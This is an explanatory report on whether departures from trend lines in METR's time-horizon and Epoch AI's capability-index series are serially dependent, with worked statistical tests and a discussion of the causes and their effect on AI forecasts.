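# Serial dependence in AI capability results and its effect on forecasts

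## What series do forecasters extrapolate, and what does independence mean for them?

A series of measurements is serially dependent when one result's departure from the trend helps to predict the departure of a later one. Statisticians check for this because related results carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Forecasters of artificial intelligence often take a short series of evaluation results, one per AI model, draw a straight line through them and extend it. When they state how far off the line might be, they usually treat each result's departure from it as unrelated to the one before.

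Forecasters often extrapolate two series. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, publishes the time horizon. Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to many hours. For most tasks, METR timed skilled people doing the work and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model attempted each task about eight times.

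From these successes and failures METR fits a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the curve gives 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task (own calculation). METR explains in a later review of the method that it fits the curve separately for each model, so one model's results do not affect another's estimate.

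To estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues ran a second fit, regressing the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling adds the same amount whether it runs from two seconds to four or from one hour to two. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The fitted line implies that the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

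The points on this chart can move after publication. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time over the full period hardly changed, at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

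A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Any single benchmark is informative only for a while, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale that outlasts each of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model m a capability C, every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and relate them by

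score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The input is 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs (own calculation). A least-squares fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. Models with results on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks on a common scale. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a model with results only on the second can still be placed on that scale.

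The scale has no natural zero, because adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% (own calculation). For its public index, Epoch AI rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index requires at least four benchmark results per model.

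The fit that produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not use release dates, so the method does not build in the steady rise that appears when Epoch AI plots the scores against time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Unlike METR's curves, though, ECI scores all come from one joint fit, so new benchmark results for one model can slightly shift the scores of others.

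### The trend model and its departures

Both series lead to the same equation:

y = a + bt + e

For METR's series, y is the logarithm of the horizon, and for Epoch's it is the ECI score. The release date is t, the growth rate is b, and e is everything the line leaves out, such as an unusually good training run, a suite of tasks that happens to suit one model, or measurement noise. In the textbook model, e averages zero at every date, has the same spread throughout, and is independent from one result to the next. This is the fixed-trend picture, in which results scatter around a line and each departure is temporary.

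Two departures from a trend line are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Kwa and colleagues found o3 well above their long-run line. If departures are independent, a forecaster who trusted the line would learn nothing from this about the next model's departure, and would expect that model to land on the line. If departures are related, the next model will probably land above the line too.

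A forecaster can't observe e directly but can compute the residual, which is the gap between an observed result and the fitted trend. Forecasters usually measure whether residuals are related with the autocorrelation at lag k, the correlation between the series and itself k steps earlier. For residuals, which average zero, they multiply each residual by the one k places later, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared residuals. A value near +1 means that departures from the trend persist, and a clearly negative value at lag 1 means that neighbouring results tend to fall on opposite sides of the trend line.

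In an invented example, series A is 14, 16, 18, 21, 25, 29. Series B has the same six residuals in a different order.

| t | Fitted line, 10 + 3t | Series A | Residual A | Series B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 14 | +1 | 14 | +1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 15 | −1 |
| 3 | 19 | 18 | −1 | 19 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 21 | −1 | 22 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 | −1 |
| 6 | 28 | 29 | +1 | 29 | +1 |

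In series A, only one pair of neighbouring residuals has a non-zero product, (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the squared residuals sum to 4, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is 1/4 = 0.25. In series B, the products sum to −2, so it is −2/4 = −0.50. Ordinary regression gives the same slope and standard error for both series because its formulas do not use the order of the residuals.

The raw scores, by contrast, have almost the same lag-1 autocorrelation in both series (0.49 in A and 0.48 in B), since both climb from 14 to 29. Any rising series has high values next to high values, so AI results can easily appear to depend on one another. The slope b already captures this pattern. Forecasters still need to know whether the residuals are related once the slope is accounted for.

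Ho and colleagues report a close fit between Epoch's capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for). Two measures that both rise for years will usually agree this well, so the R² doesn't show whether a model that beats METR's trend also beats Epoch's.

The residuals in series A start positive, fall and then rise again. Fitting a straight line to a path that curves upwards produces the same pattern. Dependent departures from a straight trend and independent departures from a curved one can produce identical numbers, so a test for serial dependence is always partly a test of whether the fitted trend has the right shape.

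### Attempts, tasks and successive models

Results can depend on one another across repeated attempts by one model on one task, across different tasks within a suite, and across successive models.

Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where it posts new measurements, reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result on about 3% of tasks (own calculation). Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

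Tasks also resemble one another. METR's suite contains families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that solves one member of a family will often solve the others. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family and computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts. It refits the curve after each redraw and records how much the horizon varies. In the ECI, benchmarks take the place of tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on a benchmark with images, so the errors in individual benchmark scores also have a pattern.

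METR's bootstrap handles both kinds of similarity reasonably well, and it estimates how much a model's horizon might have differed with other tasks or other attempts. Serial dependence in the trend is a matter of whether one release's departure from the trend line helps predict the next release's departure. Resampling within a single model's results cannot reveal that. Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models themselves as a check on their forecast, but an ordinary bootstrap of that kind draws models without regard to their order and so assumes they are independent. Uncertainty within each model's results is still connected to dependence between models, because models that face the same tasks share any error the tasks introduce.

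### How many results there are

Trend fits of this kind normally use frontier records, meaning results higher than every earlier result on the same measure. Kwa and colleagues used 12 frontier models. In its updated release of January 2026, METR counts 17 state-of-the-art models under the old suite and 11 under the new one, or 14 including the earlier estimates it carries over for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It has added only a few records since. When it posted a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also skips some models for lack of capacity, so a missing model was not necessarily weak.

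The ECI series is not much longer. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Counting GPT-4, that makes 18 or 19 records, depending on whether the 17 include Claude 3 Opus overtaking GPT-4. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

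With so few points, the benchmark for "no dependence" is below zero. Fitting a line forces the residuals to sum to zero and have no slope, which pushes neighbours towards opposite signs. For n evenly spaced results with independent, normally distributed departures from the trend, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals averages −2/n, which is −0.33 for six results, −0.18 for eleven and −0.11 for eighteen (own calculation). With six results it cannot exceed 0.27, so series A's 0.25 is close to the maximum, even though it looks modest. A common rule of thumb treats an autocorrelation as notable only beyond 2/√n, which is 0.82 for six results, so by that rule no six-point series could show positive dependence around a fitted line.

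Real releases are not evenly spaced either. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, while o3 took the record from Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days. A lag-1 autocorrelation counts both gaps as one step, although whatever links models released two weeks apart may well fade over a year.

The scores also contain measurement error. Epoch puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3) and o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5), so the gap between the two records is about as large as the uncertainty in each. When these errors are independent across models, they pull the measured autocorrelation towards zero and can hide real persistence in the underlying capability.

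## Why might one evaluation result depend on the one before?

A result can be above the trend because the model is more capable than the trend predicts or because the measurement came out too high. A real lead persists if the next model builds on the same work, and a measurement error persists if the next model is tested on the same tasks. Most of the mechanisms below produce positive dependence, where high results tend to follow high results, but a few work in the opposite direction. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, but the claim that compute and release decisions cause dependence rests mostly on argument.

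### Shared ancestry

A new model often inherits its base model, training data, code and staff from a predecessor, and developers may also train it on another model's outputs. If one of these inputs is unusually good, several models in a row benefit, so the dependence is positive. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 in Epoch AI's data, and seven of the 12 steps from one record to the next were from one OpenAI model to another (own count).

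The most direct evidence of inheritance comes from open models, whose developers often state which model they started from. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark results of 2,934 such models. Averaging the results of a model's immediate relatives gave predictions that correlated at 0.52 with the actual results. Predictions from a neural network given the model's architecture, type and size, but not its parents, correlated at 0.26. Inheritance also varied by skill. Among models derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B, the relatives' average correlated at 0.43 with results on graduate-level science questions but at only 0.18 with results on following instructions, probably because fine-tuning changes instruction following more. Most of these models are light modifications or merges of others, so they are much more closely related than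 two generations of a frontier model are.

Researchers have studied whether models from different developers make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where guessing would give 33%.

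Kim and colleagues regressed this agreement on the features of each pair. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often there than two average models (own calculation from their coefficients). Frontier models are the most accurate available, so two of them probably share more mistakes than an average pair, even when different companies built them.

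Newer studies mostly support this, but they differ on how much the developer matters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 current models from nine providers and found an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. The correlation was slightly higher for pairs from the same provider than for pairs from different providers (0.53 against 0.46 on the easier benchmarks, and 0.40 against 0.38 on the harder one). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, but at only 0.07 between frontier models and open-weight ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found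 an error correlation of 0.59 between different models, with no clear difference between related and unrelated models.

These correlations have several possible causes. Chen's measure counts any question that two models both get wrong, so questions that are hard for all models produce some of the correlation even if the models have nothing else in common. This affects Kim and colleagues' measure less, because it depends on which wrong answer each model gave, but unrelated models can still give the same wrong answer if it is plausible.

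Shared mistakes also do not necessarily imply serial dependence. Two models can miss the same questions without both being above the trend, because the trend concerns how many questions a model gets right, while these studies concern which ones.

Closely related models do not always have similar residuals. GPT-5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line when it came out in August 2025. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher two months later, by which time the line had risen by 2.4 points, so it was about 2.1 points below the line (own calculation). A new model keeps its predecessor's lead over a rising trend only if its score rises by as much as the trend does.

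### The same tasks and the same scoring code

Shared errors matter more when every model is tested on the same limited set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, so they trust the slope of the trend more than any single estimate.

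Comparisons between models benefit from this. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, notes that error bars for relative comparisons are "a bit smaller" because model performance is correlated. If two log-horizons have errors with the same standard deviation s and correlation ρ, the error in the difference between them has standard deviation

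s√(2(1 − ρ))

If two estimates each have standard error s and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.41s, so a comparison would be less precise than either estimate. The standard error of the difference falls below s only when the correlation between the errors, ρ, exceeds 0.5. If METR's author means that comparisons are more precise than a single estimate, the errors correlate at somewhat more than 0.5 (own inference).

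Shared error creates serial dependence only when it affects some stretch of the series more than the rest. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down, and one that grows steadily with the release date changes the slope, but neither changes the residuals. METR's suite can easily produce uneven errors because it has few tasks at any one length. If its three-hour tasks happen to be easy, models with horizons near three hours will all score too high, while the scores of models with horizons of a few minutes will barely change. Successive frontier models usually have similar horizons, so they share this kind of error, and the dependence is positive.

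METR's correction of March 2026 shows how a mistake in the scoring code affects many models' results at once. METR explains in its review of the method that it had fitted each model's success curve with a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty on 3 March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

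The direction of the error follows from the formula for the curve. Take a task of typical length t₀ for the suite, and let L be the logarithm of a model's odds of success on it. Rearranging METR's formula gives

log h = log t₀ + L/β

The observed successes and failures roughly fix L, while the penalty shrinks β, so L/β moves further from zero. This raises the horizon for strong models, whose L is positive, lowers it for weak models, whose L is negative, and hardly changes it for models in between. METR reports the same pattern. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds on 88% of typical tasks has L = 2, and lowering β from 0.80 to 0.75 raises its horizon by 18% (own calculation).

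A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR estimated for the period since 2023 (own calculation). The mistake lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so a trend line through the uncorrected horizons was somewhat too steep. Part of the shared error therefore looked like faster growth rather than a run of high residuals, and no test on the residuals could have found that part.

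Other parts of METR's method could still have a similar effect, raising the latest group of results together. Using other reasonable success curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated length of tasks probably inflate the longest horizons too, because tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have been overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers frontier models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is plausible, and it makes no substantial difference to models before Opus 4.5.

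Scoring code can also favour models that answer in a similar style. An early version of Chen's grader looked for the first letter of a multiple-choice answer and misread models that wrote at length. Correcting it changed accuracy by an average of five percentage points per model, and by 26 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Faulty answer keys may matter less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flags 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

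### Slow common drivers

Compute and investment affect every developer at once. Kwa and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute doubles every six to ten months. The slope of the trend line already captures this steady growth. Dependence arises when compute or investment departs from its own trend and shifts several releases in the same direction. If a chip shortage delayed every developer by two months, each new model would have a horizon about 27% below METR's post-2023 trend until supply recovered (own calculation).

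Changes in training methods can also make one result depend on the one before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that several changes arrived within a few months of one another in 2024: developers used more compute when running models, trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues suggest that using reinforcement learning to make models better at long sequences of actions may have sped up progress since 2024. They also consider that this may have been a one-time gain, in which case progress will slow once developers have made the easy improvements. A one-time gain would put several models above the long-run trend, and later models would drift back towards it.

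Two feedback effects would change the dependence in opposite directions. Kwa and colleagues expect AI systems to take over a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. A model ahead of the trend would then help its developer build the next one sooner, which is positive dependence. Kwa and colleagues also expect developers to respond to compute limits by investing more in better algorithms, which would make up part of a shortfall in later models and weaken the dependence.

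These explanations are plausible but mostly untested. A direct test would check whether models score above the capability trend when compute has recently been above its own trend. This would be difficult with only one or two dozen frontier records, particularly when the drivers change together, as they did in 2024.

### Choosing and filling in the data

Analysts can also create dependence themselves. Fitting a trend only to frontier records does this, because each record has to beat the last. Let r be a record's residual, b the growth rate and d the time to the next record. The next residual must then satisfy

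next r > r − bd

Selecting only records produces positive dependence, because the higher one record is, the higher the next has to be. The effect is strongest when records come close together. Epoch AI's trend rises 14 points a year, so it rose by only 0.6 points in the 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. To count as a record, o3 needed a residual no more than 0.6 points below Gemini's (own calculation).

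Selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky measurements. Suppose two models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about what Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.2 Pro implies. The higher of the two scores will be too high by 0.7 points on average, and the highest of five such scores by 1.5 points. Both figures are upper limits, because errors that all models share don't affect which one scores highest. For comparison, the median step between the 13 records is 2.2 points (own calculations).

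When luck makes a record score too high, the gain leading up to it looks larger than it was and the next gain looks smaller. Measurement error therefore tends to make successive gains negatively correlated, even when the residuals from a trend line are positively correlated. An analyst can get opposite signs from the same data, depending on whether they use gains or residuals.

A series that contains only record scores also leaves out results from periods when no model sets a record. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. Epoch AI lists at least 20 models released between then and 13 August, and none beat it. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.6 on 24 July, about 2.1 points below the trend line that day (own calculation). The trend fit excludes all of these later results, so a run of frontier models below the line appears in the series only as a gap between dates.

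Epoch AI checked its analysis of acceleration with four versions of the data:

| Version | What enters the fit | What happens to neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Models that beat every earlier model | Every step is positive, and lucky scores appear too often |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Steps can be negative, but models still share ancestors and tasks |
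| Daily best | The best score so far, repeated each day until someone beats it | Values are identical except on days with a new record |
| Daily interpolation | Points on straight lines between records | Each value depends on the record before it and the one after |

Carrying the best score forward each day between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026 turns 13 records into about 635 daily values but adds no new scores. On a day without a record, the residual falls by the trend's daily growth of 0.04 points. A straight line fitted to these daily values leaves residuals with a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.96 (own calculation). This is almost no evidence about AI progress, because the autocorrelation would be close to 1 even if the 13 records scattered independently around their trend. A regression that treated the 635 values as independent would greatly overstate the precision of its estimates.

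Analysts may fill in values for the days between releases because counting by release gives extra weight to periods when developers release often. Interpolating between records, instead of repeating the last one, also stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But interpolation is a problem in forecasting, because the value for a given day depends on a later record that nobody had seen yet.

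Epoch AI partly accounted for the repetition when it checked how stable its results were. It dropped single models from the versions based on releases, and blocks of consecutive days, each 10% of the data, from the daily versions. Dropping a single day would have changed almost nothing, because the days on either side hold nearly the same value. In a 635-day series, a block lasts about 64 days, slightly longer than the average gap of 53 days between records (own calculation), so dropping one usually removes at least some real information.

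### What developers decide to release and train for

Developers see their test results before they publish anything. A developer who delays or cancels a disappointing model removes a low result from the public series, and if several developers do this, the published results will stay higher than the full set would be. Holding an improvement back for the next model would instead produce negative dependence, because it lowers one result and raises the next. Competition may also affect timing. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. That could reflect a race or a coincidence, and the two can't be distinguished from public dates and scores.

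Training for particular kinds of tasks has a more visible effect on results. METR's author observes that developers can turn any task that can be graded automatically into a training exercise, and that they train models extensively on such exercises. Benchmarks like METR's consist of the same kind of task. If a developer puts more effort into coding exercises, coding results will tend to rise for several models in a row, which is positive dependence. Moving that effort elsewhere would end the run. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on that set-up, but warns that a change is hard to detect with only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

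Targeted training is hard to distinguish from a general skill that happens to help with the tasks in a test suite. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to about seven. The difference comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so a successor that keeps this skill will probably gain as much from the same few tasks.

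## Do the published series show serial dependence?

A limited search found no published test for serial dependence in the residuals of METR's or Epoch AI's trend. Unless a source is named, the figures below are this report's calculations, mostly from the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

The 13 ECI records set since September 2024 show no sign of serial dependence around a straight line. A single line through all 18 records since GPT-4 leaves serially correlated residuals, but a change in the growth rate during 2024 would produce the same pattern. With so few results, the tests would miss a good deal of real dependence.

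### Three tests

The lag-1 autocorrelation uses the products of neighbouring residuals. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which James Durbin and Geoffrey Watson devised around 1950, uses the differences between neighbours instead:

d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

If neighbours are alike, the differences are small and d is near 0. If they alternate in sign, d approaches 4, and unrelated residuals give a value around 2. The invented series A and B from earlier have values of 1.0 and 2.5. The two measures are closely connected, since

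d = 2(1 − r) − (e₁² + eₙ²)/Σeₜ²

where r is the lag-1 autocorrelation and e₁ and eₙ are the first and last residuals. The last term is usually small, but it matters when a series begins or ends far from its trend line.

The exact cut-off for d depends on the dates in the regression, so the standard tables give two bounds. For 13 results and a 5% test, a value below 1.01 indicates positive dependence, a value above 1.34 does not, and anything in between is inconclusive. For 18 results the bounds are 1.16 and 1.39.

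A runs test uses only the signs of the residuals. A run is an unbroken stretch of residuals with the same sign, and positive dependence produces fewer and longer runs. With p positive and q negative residuals in random order, the expected number of runs is 1 + 2pq/(p + q). One extreme result can't dominate this test, but a residual of 0.01 counts as much as a residual of 9.

Like the autocorrelation, the other two tests don't account for the time between releases. The gaps between consecutive records in the latest 13 range from 16 to 104 days. If the correlation between departures from the line halved every 60 days, it would be 0.83 across the shortest gap and 0.30 across the longest. A runs test counts four consecutive results below the line as one run, whether they arrived within a month or over two years.

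### The 13 records since September 2024

The first of these records is o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. A straight line fitted to the 13 scores starts at 137.3 and rises by 14.2 points a year, which matches the line Epoch AI published. The table shows the residuals from this line and from a second line fitted to all 18 records since GPT-4.

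| Record | Release date | ECI | Residual, 13-record line | Residual, 18-record line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | | +9.30 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | | −3.52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | | −3.91 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | | −3.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | | −4.21 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
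| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | +1.65 | +1.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | −0.43 | −0.18 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | +1.38 | +1.65 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | −0.31 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | −0.07 | +0.37 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | −2.15 | −1.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | −1.01 | −0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | +0.11 | +0.74 |
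| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | −0.92 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | +0.32 | +1.08 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | +1.58 | +2.41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | +0.53 | +1.43 |

For the 13-record line, the products of neighbouring residuals add up to 0.38 and the squared residuals to 14.71, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.03. The Durbin-Watson statistic is 1.90, well above the upper bound. The residuals form eight runs of the same sign, and random order would give 7.5 on average. Independent results with these release dates would have an average autocorrelation of −0.15 and an average Durbin-Watson statistic of 2.17. Both observed values therefore point slightly towards positive dependence, but are easily within the range of chance.

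The autocorrelation is near zero because the totals for short and long gaps nearly cancel. Six of the 12 neighbouring pairs are less than 50 days apart, and their products add up to +2.52. The other six are 55 to 104 days apart, and their products add up to −2.14. We would expect this pattern if dependence faded within a couple of months. But most of the positive total comes from a single pair, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and six pairs are far too few to establish a pattern.

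Epoch AI's revisions to its scores can be as large as the standard deviation of the residuals, about 1.2 points. In an earlier edition of the index, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put o3-pro at 148.75, 1.24 points higher than in the September 2026 table. That score would move o3-pro from 0.3 points below the current line to 0.9 above it. The other records that appear in both editions moved by less than one point. More revisions are likely, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a Bayesian model for the index in November 2026, after these scores were published.

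### One line across a change in growth

The line through all 18 records has a similar slope, 13.6 points a year, but fits much worse. GPT-4 is 9.3 points above the line. The next five records, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to o1-mini in September, are all below it, and most of the later records are above it. As in series A, the residuals are high, then low, then high again, which an upward bend in the trend would explain.

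| Records and trend | Points a year | R² | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Durbin-Watson | Runs (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 since o1-mini, one line | 14.2 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.90 | 8 (7.5) |
| 18 since GPT-4, one line | 13.6 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 1.23 | 9 (10.0) |
| 17 since Claude 3 Opus, one line | 15.8 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 5 (9.2) |
| 18 since GPT-4, separate lines before and from o1-mini | 2.3, then 14.2 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 11 (10.0) |

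The tests give conflicting results for the 18-record line. Its Durbin-Watson statistic of 1.23 is in the inconclusive band. That band exists only because the tables are not specific to any set of dates, and for these 18 dates the 5% cut-off is just under the upper bound of 1.39. Independent results would produce a value as low as 1.23 only about 2% of the time. But the autocorrelation of 0.12 is unremarkable, and the runs test shows no evidence of serial dependence.

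GPT-4 accounts for most of the disagreement. It contributes 52% of the squared residuals and comes first in the series, so the end term in the formula for d is unusually large. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are also on opposite sides of the line, and the product of their residuals, −32.7, cancels most of the +52.9 from the other 16 pairs. Those two models were released 352 days apart, so they hardly count as neighbours. When the line is refitted without GPT-4, the 17 residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.36 and a Durbin-Watson statistic of 1.28, which both suggest positive dependence.

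The result of the runs test also changes, though on very thin evidence. The 17 residuals form five runs, and random order would produce so few only 2.4% of the time. But GPT-5.2 Pro is just 0.003 points below this line, less than the rounding in Epoch AI's table. If it were just above the line, there would be seven runs, and random order would produce so few about 16% of the time.

Fitting separate lines to the five records before o1-mini and the 13 from o1-mini onwards reduces the autocorrelation to zero and the sum of squared residuals from 167 to 19. Much of the apparent dependence in the 18-record series therefore comes from fitting one line to data with two rates of growth.

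This doesn't prove that the growth rate changed. Fitting separate lines removes real dependence from the residuals as well as real bends, and with two lines fitted to these dates, independent results would have an average autocorrelation of about −0.18. Long-lasting shocks around a straight trend can also produce a run of low results followed by a run of high ones. Epoch AI compared one line with two joined segments using scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, and the two segments did better. Those scores assume independent residuals, so the comparison didn't include a straight trend with dependent residuals.

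A high R² does not rule out dependence either, because the order of the residuals does not affect it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its trend through 15 frontier models and treated this as strong evidence of exponential growth. In the ECI data, the line through 17 records has a slightly higher R² than the line through 13, even though only the 17-record line leaves an obvious pattern in its residuals.

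Prediction errors would be more informative. In its report on acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, predicted the later results, added one more result and repeated the process. It ranked the curves by the average size of their errors. It did not report whether a curve that underestimated one release also underestimated the next, which would be a direct sign of dependence. A test for this would need to account for the same release appearing in several overlapping forecasts.

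### METR's time horizons

The same test on METR's series gives a similar result. Epoch AI's data for the earlier edition include METR horizons from the older task suite, with 13 records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR has since adopted a larger suite and corrected its scoring, so the exact figures would differ today.

A line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons gives a doubling time of 173 days. GPT-4 is 53% above the line, the next six records are all below it, and Claude Opus 4.5 is 57% above it. The residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.15. Their Durbin-Watson statistic is 1.15, which is inside the inconclusive band for 13 results but below the cut-off of about 1.34 for these particular dates. The residuals form seven runs above or below the line, almost exactly the number expected if they were independent.

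Fitting a separate line to the ten records from o1-preview (September 2024) onwards gives a doubling time of 136 days and removes the positive dependence. The autocorrelation is −0.44, which is low but within the range expected by chance for ten results. About three-quarters of the negative total comes from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released five days apart. The first is 26% below the line and the second is 28% above it. Frontier capability could really have jumped that much in five days, but METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, so the measurement error could also be large.

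The shape of METR's trend is also uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trend shapes to the newer task suite and finds that they fit past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A result that belongs to a long run of results on the same side of one curve may be an isolated departure from another.

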